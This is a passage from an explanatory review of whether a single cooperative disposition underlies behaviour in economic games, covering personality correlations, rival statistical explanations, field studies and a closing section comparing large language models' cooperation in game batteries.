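| Ultimatum responder's acceptance | Reciprocity, temporal conflict | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

(The correlations for social dilemmas also include some studies with repeated play.)

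The evidence on honesty-humility largely fits the account's predictions. The trait matters most for dictators and trustees, who can keep the money without consequences, and less for trustors and proposers, whose partners can still react. It has almost no relation to responders' decisions. Narcissism and accepting offers correlate at 0.00, also as predicted.

Other results fit less well. HEXACO agreeableness should not predict how much dictators give, since they have nothing to forgive, but it correlates with their gifts at 0.11. Some of that correlation may come from agreeableness's overlap with honesty-humility. The two traits correlated at 0.27 in one American sample, or about 0.31 after correction for measurement error. Multiplying 0.31 by honesty-humility's own correlation with gifts, 0.26, gives 0.08, so the overlap could account for most of the 0.11. Trust propensity should not predict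 dictators' gifts either, since nobody can let them down, but it correlates with them at 0.13. There is hardly any support for temporal conflict, as self-control correlates at −0.02 with proposers' offers and 0.05 with responders' acceptance.

Openness to experience correlates with all six decisions at between 0.05 and 0.08, even though it has no link to any of the four openings and so should not predict any of the decisions. *Personality and prosocial behavior* (Kline, Bankert and colleagues, 2019), a smaller meta-analysis of 15 experiments and nearly 2,500 observations, also found that openness predicts prosocial behavior. Agreeableness was the only other Big Five trait that did.

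### The test of equal proportions

If one disposition produced all six decisions, the strength of honesty-humility's association with a decision, divided by that of HEXACO agreeableness, would be the same for each. The ratio is similar for dictators (0.26 ÷ 0.11 = 2.4), trustees (2.0) and social dilemmas (about 2.3), but it is only 0.2 for responders, for whom forgiveness matters, not fairness. This agrees with the earlier finding that rejecting low offers has little to do with generosity, and the evidence here doesn't depend on comparing one game with another.

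The trustor's decision also doesn't fit the pattern when honesty-humility is compared with trust propensity. Honesty-humility predicts dictators' gifts twice as strongly as trust propensity does (0.26 against 0.13), but it predicts trustors' transfers less strongly (0.11 against 0.16). Given the standard errors, this reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The two traits were often measured in different studies, though, and differences in participants or procedures could shift the ratios somewhat.

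The results therefore suggest that a common disposition underlies dictators' gifts, trustees' returns and perhaps contributions in social dilemmas. Sending money as a trustor seems to depend on both that disposition and beliefs about other people, while accepting or rejecting an offer depends on something else.

### Politeness and compassion

Big Five agreeableness can also be divided into politeness and compassion. Politeness means respecting others and restraining aggressive or norm-breaking impulses, and it resembles honesty-humility. Compassion is emotional concern for others. Someone can be careful not to take advantage of people without being much moved by their troubles.

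Kun Zhao, Eamonn Ferguson and Luke Smillie separated the two in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*. They had 340 American Mechanical Turk workers divide 10 points as dictators. Each worker then got 5 points to spend as an observer of someone else's dictator game. Half could spend them to punish the dictator, as in the game described earlier. The other half could spend them to compensate the recipient, who gained three points for each one spent. Observers stated what they would do for every transfer from nothing to an equal split.

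| Trait | Gift as dictator | Points spent on compensation | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Compassion | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Honesty-humility | 0.30 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| HEXACO agreeableness | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Compassion's correlation with gifts drops to 0.03 once politeness is held constant, so compassionate people were no more generous as dictators than equally polite people who were less compassionate. As observers, however, they gave more compensation to mistreated recipients. They could have done this to raise the total payout, because compensation triples the money, and 29% of observers compensated even a recipient who had received half. But compassion did not significantly predict who did that, which suggests that compassionate people were responding to the mistreatment.

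The evidence for the split is moderate. Among the 170 people who could compensate, politeness predicted gifts better than compassion did (0.27 against 0.14, p = 0.03), and compassion predicted compensation better than politeness did (0.27 against 0.11, p = 0.01). Both tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only differences in the expected direction. With two-tailed tests, the first difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

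Zhao and colleagues suggest that politeness and honesty-humility may be how the cooperative phenotype appears in questionnaires. That fits the results for dictator gifts. However, the best predictor of compensation was the observer's own gift as a dictator, with a correlation of 0.42, rather than any personality trait. Gifts also correlated with punishment at 0.32, close to the figure for observers in Tokyo. If politeness and compassion were the only link between giving and compensating, the correlations above imply that the two would correlate at only about 0.03. So two prosocial decisions can be strongly correlated even when their correlations with personality traits are quite different.

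### Is there a dark factor?

Psychologists have separate questionnaires for many antisocial traits, including narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018) proposed that these traits share a "dark core", often called the dark factor. Like the cooperative phenotype, the dark factor is a proposed general factor, and the two might be the same factor with opposite signs.

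Honesty-humility correlates strongly and negatively with several dark traits, and in the table above Machiavellianism looks roughly like its opposite. But as Thielmann and colleagues describe the dark core proposal, dark traits involve harming others as well as lacking good traits. In the terms used earlier for spite, the dark core would include both selfish people, whose weight w on another person's euro is about zero, and people whose w is negative.

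Thielmann and colleagues derive rival predictions from the two views, using an index of how far the players' interests conflict in a social dilemma:

K = (R − P) ÷ (T − S).

R is what each player earns if both cooperate, P is what each earns if both defect, T is what a lone defector earns, and S is what a lone cooperator earns. A low K means that defecting is tempting. The prisoner's dilemma at the start, with payoffs of 5, 3, 7 and 1, has a K of 0.33. If dark traits are the reverse of honesty-humility, both should matter most when K is low. If dark traits include a wish to harm others, they may matter most when K is high, because people with these traits would then defect even though they gain little by it.

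That second result would not settle the question, though. In a game with payoffs of 9, 3, 10 and 2, where K is 0.75, a player cooperates if her w is above 1/7. In the game with a K of 0.33, her w must be above 1/2. The milder game therefore separates selfish people from slightly generous ones, while the harsher game separates the moderately generous from the very generous. If dark questionnaires distinguish mostly among people at the low end of w, they would predict play best in the milder game even with w as the only dimension.

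Judging by the correlations for each game, dark traits may show up as selfishness more than as spite. A spiteful responder should reject low offers, but psychopathy correlates with acceptance at only −0.04 and Machiavellianism at −0.02. The correlations for envy (−0.10) and aggression (−0.08) are slightly stronger. Sadism, the trait closest to spite, correlates with cooperation in social dilemmas at −0.04, but that estimate comes from only 675 people. Its 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.05, so the correlation could be as strong as HEXACO agreeableness's.

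A better test would let the same people give money to strangers and also pay to destroy the money of strangers who have done nothing to them. If dark-trait scores predict destruction only among people who give nothing, a single dimension from generosity to spite is enough to explain both behaviors. If the scores also predict destruction among people who give generously, the dark factor can't be the reverse of the cooperative phenotype.

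### What correlations this small can show

The strongest correlation in the first table is 0.26, between honesty-humility and dictators' gifts. Honesty-humility therefore accounts for about 7% of the variance in gifts, and someone in the upper half on honesty-humility has roughly a 58% chance of being in the upper half on gifts. The correlation is too weak to predict one person's choice, but it is based on more than 10,000 participants, so the relation is not in doubt. Samples of this size also make some null results informative. Extraversion correlates with gifts at 0.00 among 17,097 people, and the 95% interval excludes anything above 0.02.

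The correlations in that table are corrected for noise in the questionnaires but not in the games, where many participants chose only once. If a single gift has a reliability of 0.63, as within one session of McAuliffe and colleagues' experiment, correcting for noise in the games raises the correlation with honesty-humility from 0.26 to 0.33. Thielmann and colleagues cite studies in which repeated play of the same game correlated at 0.70 to 0.80, which would give a corrected correlation of about 0.30. The Norwegian figure of 0.25 across four months would give 0.52, which is probably too high for the reasons given earlier. Honesty-humility could still plausibly account for between a tenth and a quarter of the lasting differences in giving.

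Social value orientation, the weight people put on others' outcomes relative to their own, predicts play better than ordinary questionnaires do. It correlates at 0.32 with gifts, 0.40 with the amounts trustees return and 0.28 with cooperation in social dilemmas. But researchers often measure it by having people divide points between themselves and someone else, which is very nearly a dictator game, so these correlations are more like correlations between two games than between a trait and a game.

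A personality trait can predict play in economic games but explain little of why people's choices in different games correlate. Honesty-humility correlates at 0.26 with giving in dictator games and at 0.15 with contributions to public goods. If it were the only thing the two decisions had in common, they would correlate at 0.26 × 0.15 = 0.04, but the observed correlation was 0.22 in Norway and 0.31 in the United States. Social value orientation correlates more strongly with both decisions, but the same calculation gives only 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08.

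## Three explanations of positive correlations between games

Honesty-humility and social value orientation account for only a small part of the correlation between giving and contributing, so something else must account for the rest. Researchers who believe in a cooperative phenotype think that it is a general disposition to cooperate. Their inference has four premises:

1. People who cooperate more in one game tend to cooperate more in others.
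2. One factor can reproduce these correlations.
3. The factor is a real attribute of people and causes their choices.
4. The attribute is a willingness to pay costs to benefit others.

There is good evidence that cooperative choices correlate across games, and a single factor is a reasonably good fit for the decisions that benefit someone else. But a good fit does not show that the factor causes anything or that it concerns other people's welfare. Three explanations could account for the correlations. One disposition may influence choices in every game. Choices in each game may depend on many separate processes, some of which also affect choices in other games. Or the games may share features, such as anonymity and free money, that affect some people more than others. The table shows where the predictions of these explanations differ.

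| Observation | One disposition | Overlapping processes | Shared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations among similar games | One-factor pattern | Nearly a one-factor pattern, if the processes are many | Possibly a one-factor pattern |
| Correlations between games with different formats | Remain | Remain where processes overlap | Shrink or vanish |
| Cooperation outside the laboratory | Correlates with play in every game | Correlates where it uses the same processes | Does not correlate with play |
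| Effect of strengthening the cause | Every game changes, in proportion to its loading | Only games that use the strengthened process change | Only games with the relevant feature change |

### One disposition in every game

If there is one disposition, the F in the one-factor model represents a real trait, and people who have more of it cooperate more in every game. Small correlations are weaker evidence against this explanation than they seem. If two games each have a loading of 0.47 on the disposition, they will correlate at 0.47 × 0.47 = 0.22, the average that Haesevoets and colleagues (2015) found among seven games. The disposition then accounts for 22% of the variance in each game, even though one game predicts only about 5% of the variance in the other (0.22²).

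McAuliffe and colleagues use this argument to defend a broad trait. They add that a broad trait can't produce strong correlations between games if behavior in each game also has several influences of its own. The argument is correct, but it assumes that a common cause exists and shows only how much that cause would explain. Something else could produce the same correlation of 0.22.

### Many processes and no common cause

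In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson began to argue that a one-factor pattern can arise without a common cause. He was disputing Charles Spearman, who had inferred a general factor of intelligence from the correlations between mental tests. In Thomson's sampling model, the mind contains many independent processes, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random share of them. Two tests correlate because they use some of the same processes.

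In economic games, the processes might include noticing how little the other player has, feeling uneasy about keeping everything, expecting others to share, and liking round numbers. Suppose that there are 100 of them, that each varies from person to person with a variance of 1, and that a person's score in a game is the sum of the processes it uses. One game uses 50 processes and another uses 40. If both draw at random, they can expect to share 20. The two scores have variances of 50 and 40 and a covariance of 20, so they correlate at

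20 ÷ √(50 × 40) = 0.45.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, gives the general result. If N is the number of processes, and games i and j use shares pᵢ and pⱼ of them, the expected correlation is

rᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼN ÷ √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢ × pⱼ).

This equals √pᵢ × √pⱼ, the product of one number for each game. The one-factor model has exactly this form, with √p as the loading. The game that uses half of the processes has a loading of 0.71, and the one that uses 40% has a loading of 0.63.

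Adding games does not reveal the difference. If a third and a fourth game use 30% and 20% of the processes, the six expected correlations range from 0.24 to 0.45, and one factor reproduces all of them. Testing the one-factor model takes at least four games, and the correlations among these four would fit it even though no single disposition exists.

These are expected values, and the actual overlap depends on the draw. With 100 processes, the two games above will usually share between 15 and 25, which gives a correlation between 0.34 and 0.56. With only ten processes, they could easily share one or three instead of two, which would give a correlation of 0.22 or 0.67. The one-factor pattern is close to perfect only when there are very many processes. According to *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, it can then come arbitrarily close to the pattern of a factor model. With only a handful of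 motives, like the five that the earlier games tried to separate, the correlations would usually depart visibly from that pattern.

In Thomson's model, each game correlates at √p with the sum of all 100 processes, so a researcher who estimates a general factor is estimating that sum. People with a high total cooperate more on average, but the total doesn't cause their choices, and raising it would require changing the processes one at a time. *Measuring mental capacity*, which compares the two models for intelligence, concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

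Tredoux objects that Thomson assumed what he claimed to explain. Shared processes produce positive correlations only if each one raises the score on every test that uses it. Tredoux argues that a set of such processes is general intelligence divided into parts.

The assumption is also hard to satisfy for economic games. McAuliffe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which thinking carefully, rather than following habit, reduced sharing in games where sharing can't benefit the sharer but not in games where it can. If some processes raise cooperation in one game and lower it in another, games that involve the same processes can have a zero or negative correlation.

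The sampling model also has difficulty explaining which tests have high loadings. They should be the tests that use the most processes, but van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, report Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck's objection that some very narrow mental tests have high loadings too. The dictator game raises a similar problem. Its loading of 0.80 in McAuliffe and colleagues' data implies that it uses 64% of the processes, compared with 45% for sending money as a trustor and 49% for returning it as a trustee. Yet a dictator has the least to think about, since nobody has acted before her and nobody will respond. Thomson's defenders could reply that beliefs about other players lie outside the common stock and lower the trust game's loadings. That is possible, but a model is difficult to refute if any influence that doesn't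 fit can be put outside the stock.

### Habits that strengthen one another

Correlations can also arise because separate tendencies reinforce each other over time. A child who shares may find that others share with her, which makes her more trusting. Because she is more trusting, she enters more exchanges, where she learns to repay favors. By adulthood, people who do one of these things will tend to do the others, even if the tendencies had unrelated origins.

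Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism, and borrowed the mathematics from models of species that help one another to grow. They developed it for mental abilities, so its use for cooperation is an extrapolation. In the simplest version, each tendency xᵢ settles at

xᵢ = Kᵢ + c × (sum of the other tendencies),

where Kᵢ is the level it would have reached alone and c is the strength of the reinforcement. Suppose there are four tendencies, the K's are unrelated and equally variable, and c is 0.1. Every pair of tendencies then correlates at 0.27, and one factor with loadings of 0.52 fits perfectly. van der Maas and colleagues point out that equal reinforcement always implies exactly the same covariances as one factor with equal loadings.

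The result does not depend on these particular equations. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) shows that simple models in which variables influence one another generally produce data that latent-variable models fit. *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026) describes how researchers have applied the same idea to personality, attitudes and mental illness.

Mutual reinforcement, unlike Thomson's model, predicts that the correlations should grow as people develop. For intelligence, Gilles Gignac has argued against mutualism on the ground that the general factor is already stable from the age of three, although van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan dispute his reasoning. For cooperation, the corresponding test would be whether games correlate less among young children than among adults who make equally reliable choices.

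### The same method in every game

The last explanation is that the correlations have a common cause other than cooperativeness, namely how people respond to features the games share. Nearly all of these games involve money from an experimenter, an anonymous partner and written rules. These features can raise or lower everyone's choices without producing any correlation. They produce one only if people respond to them differently and each person responds in much the same way in every game.

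Suppose that 30% of players give 50% of their money in every game, simply because half is their habitual answer. The other 70% choose independently in each game, with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 20 points. (This would happen if a random half of them gave nothing each time and the rest gave 40%.) The habitual players give 30 points more than the others on average, which creates a covariance between any two games of

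0.3 × 0.7 × 30² = 189.

The variance in each game is this 189 plus the variance among the other players, 0.7 × 20² = 280, for a total of 469. The correlation between the games is therefore 189 ÷ 469 = 0.40.

One factor with a loading of 0.63 fits any number of such games, but it only separates people who habitually give exactly half from people who don't. Among the 70% without this habit, generosity in one game doesn't predict generosity in the next. A researcher could discover this by excluding everyone who gave exactly half in every game, which would reduce the correlation to zero.

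Leaving these people out could also remove those who give half because they care about equality. Changing the starting amounts would separate the two groups. If the dictator has 10 euros and the recipient already has 6, a gift of 2 leaves them with equal amounts. Someone who still gives 5 is acting on habit or some other motive, not a preference for equal payoffs.

Playing with free money may also make people's behavior correlate across games. Gurven and Winking (2008), in *Collective Action in Action*, argue that sharing a windfall, as players do in these games, may have little to do with sharing what one has worked for. They cite an experiment by Cherry and colleagues (2002) in which dictators who had earned the money gave very little. If some people see a windfall as something to share and others see it as their own, that difference will affect their choices in every game that uses windfalls,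 but perhaps in few situations outside the games.

A wish to look good is harder to classify. McAuliffe and colleagues cite several experiments in which people shared considerably less when they could keep the money without the experimenter or the recipient finding out. People who care most about appearing generous may therefore share in every game and describe themselves as generous in questionnaires. But they are probably also more generous in everyday life when someone is watching. This motive would be an artifact for a researcher who wants to measure altruism, but a real cause of cooperation for one who wants to predict behavior in public.

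### How much confusion can explain

Some players may contribute to a public good because they misunderstand the payoffs. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, tested this with 845 people in Lausanne. They used the same payoffs as Fehr and Gächter's game. As in the experiments of Mullett and colleagues and of Weber and colleagues, participants stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others.

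Participants did this twice, once with human partners and once with computers that contributed random amounts. They knew nobody else would earn anything in the computer version, so neither altruism nor fairness gave them a reason to contribute.

| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Contributed nothing in any case | 10% | 17% |

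Only 7% of participants cooperated conditionally with humans and contributed nothing to computers, while 65% cooperated conditionally with both. Default answers explain little of this. When the researchers filled in zeros for 64 participants, 70% changed the entries to give to a computer.

Burton-Chellew and colleagues think that confusion is probably at least part of the explanation. Many people mistake the public goods game for one in which it pays to match the others, like a stag hunt. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that information about their own payoffs reduced players' contributions the most, as one would expect if they were learning what pays. But Burton-Chellew and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have contributed when playing with computers out of a habit of cooperating, or because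 they doubted that their partners were computers.

In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, participants mostly stopped giving up money for a machine partner when no human received the machine's earnings. This makes a general habit of treating computers like people a less likely explanation for the Lausanne results, and something about the public goods game a more likely one.

Other experiments are evidence against confusion as an explanation. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which strategies would maximize their own income and which would maximize the group's. This information did not significantly change contributions, although it should have if players had contributed because they lacked it. Guangrong Wang and colleagues required players to pass a quiz about the incentives before continuing. By their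 own measure, only 2.5% of players in one experiment and 4% in another then misunderstood the game. They concluded that confusion can't explain cooperation.

*Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) replies that 74% of the players in Wang and colleagues' second experiment passed the quiz but still gave the wrong answer to a comprehension question from Burton-Chellew's earlier work. *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024) raises a separate challenge. Wang, Li and colleagues maintain their position in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*. How many players appear confused depends on which question researchers use. The 74% figure also weakens Granulo and colleagues' result, because players may read an explanation without understanding it.

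Even widespread confusion would not necessarily explain why games correlate. In Lausanne, people contributed nearly as much on average to computers as to humans, but we can't tell from averages how much of the variation between people comes from confusion. Confusion also has to affect both games to make them correlate. That is plausible for a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma, but a player in a dictator game can hardly misunderstand that giving money away leaves her with less. Confusion is therefore a poor explanation of the correlation between giving in that game and contributing to public goods, and may have weakened it by adding noise to contributions.

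### What friends and relatives report

Evidence from outside the games can help rule out shared method as an explanation. McAuliffe and colleagues collected such evidence from 276 people in Miami, 221 of them students. Each person made three kinds of decision six times each, for stakes of up to a dollar, answered questionnaires about altruism, trust and trustworthiness, and then chose how much of their game earnings to donate to three charities. As described earlier, three correlated factors fitted the 18 choices much better than one.

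The researchers also asked friends, relatives and partners to rate the participants. They received 587 replies about 221 people, all after the laboratory sessions had ended. Windfall money or confusion about the rules could not have influenced these ratings, so a correlation between the ratings and how people played would be evidence that play reflects something about the person outside the laboratory.

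Decisions in individual games mostly correlated weakly with questionnaire measures of the same trait. Gifts correlated at 0.04 with self-reported altruism and 0.03 with peer-reported altruism. Sending money correlated at 0.10 with self-reported trust and 0.03 with peer-reported trust. Returning money correlated at 0.02 with self-reported trustworthiness, but at 0.22 with peer-reported trustworthiness. Donations correlated with all three decisions (0.28 to 0.44) and with every questionnaire (0.14 to 0.31), but people made them in the same room as the other decisions and with the same windfall.

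The general factor from the bifactor model did better. The table compares it with the trustee's return, which defines the factor in this model, and with the general factor from a second session at least a week later. Asterisks mark correlations significant at the 5% level.

| Questionnaire | Returning alone, session 1 | General factor, session 1 | General factor, session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism, self-report | 0.15 | 0.20* | 0.10 |
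| Altruism, peers | 0.11 | 0.17* | 0.15 |
| Trust, self-report | 0.14 | 0.21* | 0.00 |
| Trust, peers | 0.07 | 0.19* | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness, self-report | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Trustworthiness, peers | 0.22* | 0.33* | 0.24* |

The first session modestly supports the common-cause explanation. Peers who had never seen the games described the more cooperative players as more altruistic, trusting and trustworthy, so shared method can't be the whole explanation. But the correlations with peers' reports were only 0.17 to 0.33, and most of the peers were friends and relatives, who tend to think well of the person they are rating.

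The general factor's advantage over a single game also calls for some caution. The trustee's return defines the factor, so the first two columns should be nearly the same. They probably differ because the model let gifts and transfers relate to the questionnaires only through the general factor, which meant that their own weak correlations with the questionnaires raised the factor's estimates. McAuliffe and colleagues checked this restriction by letting the parts specific to those two decisions predict the questionnaires directly, which did not improve the fit in the first session.

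It did in the second session, to which 200 people returned. Only the general factor's correlation with peer-reported trustworthiness was still significant, at 0.24, and it fell to 0.08 in the check, which let the part of giving specific to the dictator game predict trustworthiness directly. That part predicted trustworthiness at 0.32. Donations in the second session were likewise related only to peer-reported trustworthiness (0.25).

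Random choices the second time do not explain this, because choices in the same task correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 across the two sessions. That is good evidence that individuals keep roughly the same rank over a week or more. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that people arrived with a habit of sharing that protects their reputation in daily life, then learned that nobody in the laboratory would reward or punish them. By the second session, their choices may have depended less on the habit and more on how they understood the situation. Gifts, returns and donations all fell, as this explanation predicts.

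Chance may explain part of the decline between sessions. With 200 people, the study had an 80% probability of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and several of the first session's correlations were no larger than that. The general factor's correlation with peer-reported altruism hardly changed (0.17 and then 0.15), and its correlation with self-reported trustworthiness rose slightly. The clearest decline was in its correlation with self-reported trust, which fell by a statistically significant amount, from 0.21 to 0.00. The second session therefore casts doubt on whether there is a disposition that affects play equally on every occasion, but it does not show that the general factor had lost all connection with life outside the games.

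### From the laboratory to everyday life

Other researchers compared games with what people do when they don't think they are in an experiment. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, recruited 363 people in London, most of them current or former students, for three sessions in one week. Participants described their past helpfulness in the first session and played seven games in the second. As they left the third, a stranger asked them for one of five things: help carrying boxes, the use of their phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory.

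Of the 24 pairs of game decisions that the same people made, 16 had significant correlations, 13 of them positive. The three negative ones all involved accepting offers in the ultimatum game. But only one of the 48 correlations between the games and behavior outside them was significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Past helpfulness correlated significantly with only three of the eight decisions, and none of the correlations exceeded 0.20.

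Each person met only one of the five situations, so each sample had only 44 to 73 people. If every true correlation had been 0.20, about 14 of the 48 tests should still have been significant. If every one had been 0.10, about 5 should have been, and because the tests reuse the same people, that number could fall to 1 by chance. The results are therefore evidence against all the correlations being 0.20, but they can't rule out weaker ones.

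A broad disposition should also produce weak correlations here. McAuliffe and colleagues cite a principle of symmetry, under which two measures correlate strongly only if they are equally general. A single choice in a game and a single response to a stranger are very narrow measures. If the game has a loading of 0.45 on a cooperative disposition, as a typical New Zealand decision would, and lending a phone has a loading of 0.30, the two will correlate at only 0.14. Averages over many games and many everyday acts would be a fairer test.

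Gurven and Winking came closer to this with the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in the Bolivian Amazon. In one village, they compared dictator and ultimatum offers with work on a communal well, food sharing, visits, social group size, and serving and drinking home-brewed beer. In another, they compared a third-party punishment game with contributions to a feast. Most of their measures covered repeated behavior over months instead of one request.

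Two of Gurven and Winking's 20 tests found a significant correlation, but neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. People who shared more food outside the family made larger offers in the ultimatum game, and those who often drank other people's beer gave slightly less in the dictator game. Each test used between 9 and 35 people, but Gurven and Winking calculated that they would have found about 5 significant results before correction if all the true correlations were 0.20, and 13 if they were 0.40. Moderate correlations are therefore unlikely, though weak ones remain possible.

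The everyday behaviors were also mostly unrelated to one another. Only one of the 15 correlations among them was significant: men who worked more on the well also served more beer. Dictator and ultimatum offers did correlate. The shared-method explanation predicts this combination, because the games shared anonymity and windfall money while the everyday activities had little in common. But visiting neighbors and drinking beer are doubtful measures of prosociality, and practical circumstances mattered a great deal. None of the 14 men who lived near the main river, too far from the well to use it, helped to dig it. Such differences in what people stand to gain can hide a disposition that would appear if their incentives were equal.

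### Studies that could decide between them

Finding more correlations among similar games would do little to distinguish the three explanations, because all three can account for them. Varying the method would be more informative. The same people could share earned money in one task and windfalls in another, act both anonymously and under their own names, and give time or effort as well as cash. Shared method would be a weak explanation if people's generosity with anonymous windfalls predicted their generosity with earned money under their own names, and a strong one if the correlations appeared only between tasks with the same format.

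Measures of cooperativeness outside the games also need to be varied. Reports from peers who dislike a participant would be useful as well as reports from her friends, and a record of many helpful acts would be better than her response to a single request in a corridor. Such evidence could show that the games measure something that matters in ordinary life, but it wouldn't show whether the correlations come from one disposition or from overlapping processes, since a person may use the same processes outside the games.

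To separate those two explanations, researchers would have to change a cause and then measure behavior in each game. If there is one disposition, strengthening it by half a standard deviation should raise gifts, transfers and returns by 0.40, 0.33 and 0.35 standard deviations, given loadings of 0.80, 0.67 and 0.70. Under Thomson's explanation, changing one narrow process should affect only the games that use it. The manipulation has to be narrow because strengthening many of his processes at random would also raise scores in each game roughly in proportion to its loading. The Leipzig experiment, in which inducing caring raised scores on the cooperation factor, is therefore compatible with both explanations.

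To test the remaining explanations, researchers could reward people for contributing to a public good over several months, then see whether they also give more in the dictator game. Under mutual reinforcement, giving should gradually increase, whereas under a common cause it should increase only if the rewards change the underlying disposition.

Granulo and colleagues' explanation of the payoffs in the public goods game could also be used to test whether confusion causes the correlation between games, if everyone then played a prisoner's dilemma without an explanation. If the games correlate because people are confused in both, explaining the payoffs in one should weaken the correlation. If they correlate because of a cooperative disposition and confusion only adds noise, the explanation should strengthen it.

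## What batteries of games show about AI agents

Researchers can also give these games to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A program sends the model a written description of the rules, the payoffs and any earlier rounds, and the model replies with its choice. The payoffs exist only as points in that description. A battery produces a table like the one for people, with one row for each model.

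Testing for a single cooperation factor would require separate scores from at least four games in which helping others lowers a player's own payoff, and enough AI models to estimate the correlations between those scores. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant, but none fits a factor model to cooperation scores, so none properly tests for a single factor. They give indirect evidence about which behaviors go together, and some reason to doubt that an AI model's score in a game is stable enough to correlate with other measures.

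### Twenty-five models and 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the largest of these batteries, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, most of them for ten rounds. Ten of the games count as cooperation games: four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games, a commons dilemma, a game in which diners split a restaurant bill equally, and one in which going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of the players go. The other 28 cover coordination, trust, fairness, bargaining, strategic reasoning, competition and risk.

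The models had similar success rates in the coordination games, between 62% and 85%. Their cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each rate is an average over all ten cooperation games, so it can't show whether a model that contributes to public goods also cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is also less clearly defined in some of the games. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, two players who always cooperate earn 3 points each per round, but they would average 3.5 each if they took turns exploiting each other.

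Affonso says trust follows a similar pattern, citing a trust index that was lowest for GPT-5 Nano (0.03) and highest for a Claude model (0.66). The averages for each developer allow a rough check of this claim.

| Developer | Models | Cooperation rate | Trust index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 55.2% | 0.57 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4% | 0.45 |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 33.8% | 0.41 |
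| Google | 6 | 32.2% | 0.44 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 28.3% | 0.40 |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9% | 0.59 |

Across the seven developers, average cooperation and average trust correlate at only 0.09. Meta's averages come from a single model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, which had the lowest cooperation and the highest trust of the seven. Without Meta, the correlation is 0.79. The correlation across all 25 models could be quite different, and anyone could calculate it from the data Affonso has published.

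Affonso also concludes that cooperation is unrelated to how much a model demands in bargaining, since demands fell between 32% and 51% of the total whatever the cooperation rate. But those demands come from games between models. Only 16 of the 25 models played these, and the four Claude models that cooperated about 70% of the time did not. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests that cooperative models may ask for less.

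### How models respond to an opponent

In a repeated game, a player's cooperation rate depends partly on the opponent. Affonso therefore calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated in the previous round, and how often it cooperated after the opponent defected. The article describes four patterns, and another eight models fall somewhere between them.

| Pattern | Example | After cooperation | After defection | Models |
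|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 10 |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 3 |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 3 |
| Anti-reciprocator | LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 1 |

The distinction between the first two patterns is doubtful. Someone who holds a grudge keeps defecting even after the opponent resumes cooperating, but these figures take into account only the previous round. A player who copied the opponent's last move would also never cooperate after a defection. GPT-4.1, at 72.2% and 1.5%, meets the stated thresholds for a grudge-holder, although Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

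These responses matter for comparing models because the models faced different opponents. The 16 in the first group, mostly smaller ones, played one another, themselves and scripted strategies, with five trials for each combination of opponent and game. The nine frontier models played only scripted strategies, with one trial for each. Claude Opus 4.6 met opponents that had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 met opponents that had done so 50% of the time. After the first round, Opus cooperated in 68% of rounds and Haiku in 37%. If Opus had met opponents like Haiku's and responded as it did before, it would have cooperated in about

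0.50 × 92.8% + 0.50 × 4.5% = 49%

of those rounds. That would shrink the gap between the two models from about 32 percentage points to 12. The estimate is rough, because some scripted strategies copy their opponent and so cooperate more with a cooperative model. Still, much of what looks like a difference in disposition may come from the choice of opponents.

The final round is a better test of prosociality, since nobody can reward or punish a player afterwards and the prompt states how many rounds there will be. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same overall rate as Opus (69%) but cooperated in only 32% of final rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56% of the time overall but never in the final round of its 61 games. A model's overall cooperation rate therefore doesn't show whether it cooperates only when it benefits from doing so.

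### A component analysis without cooperation scores

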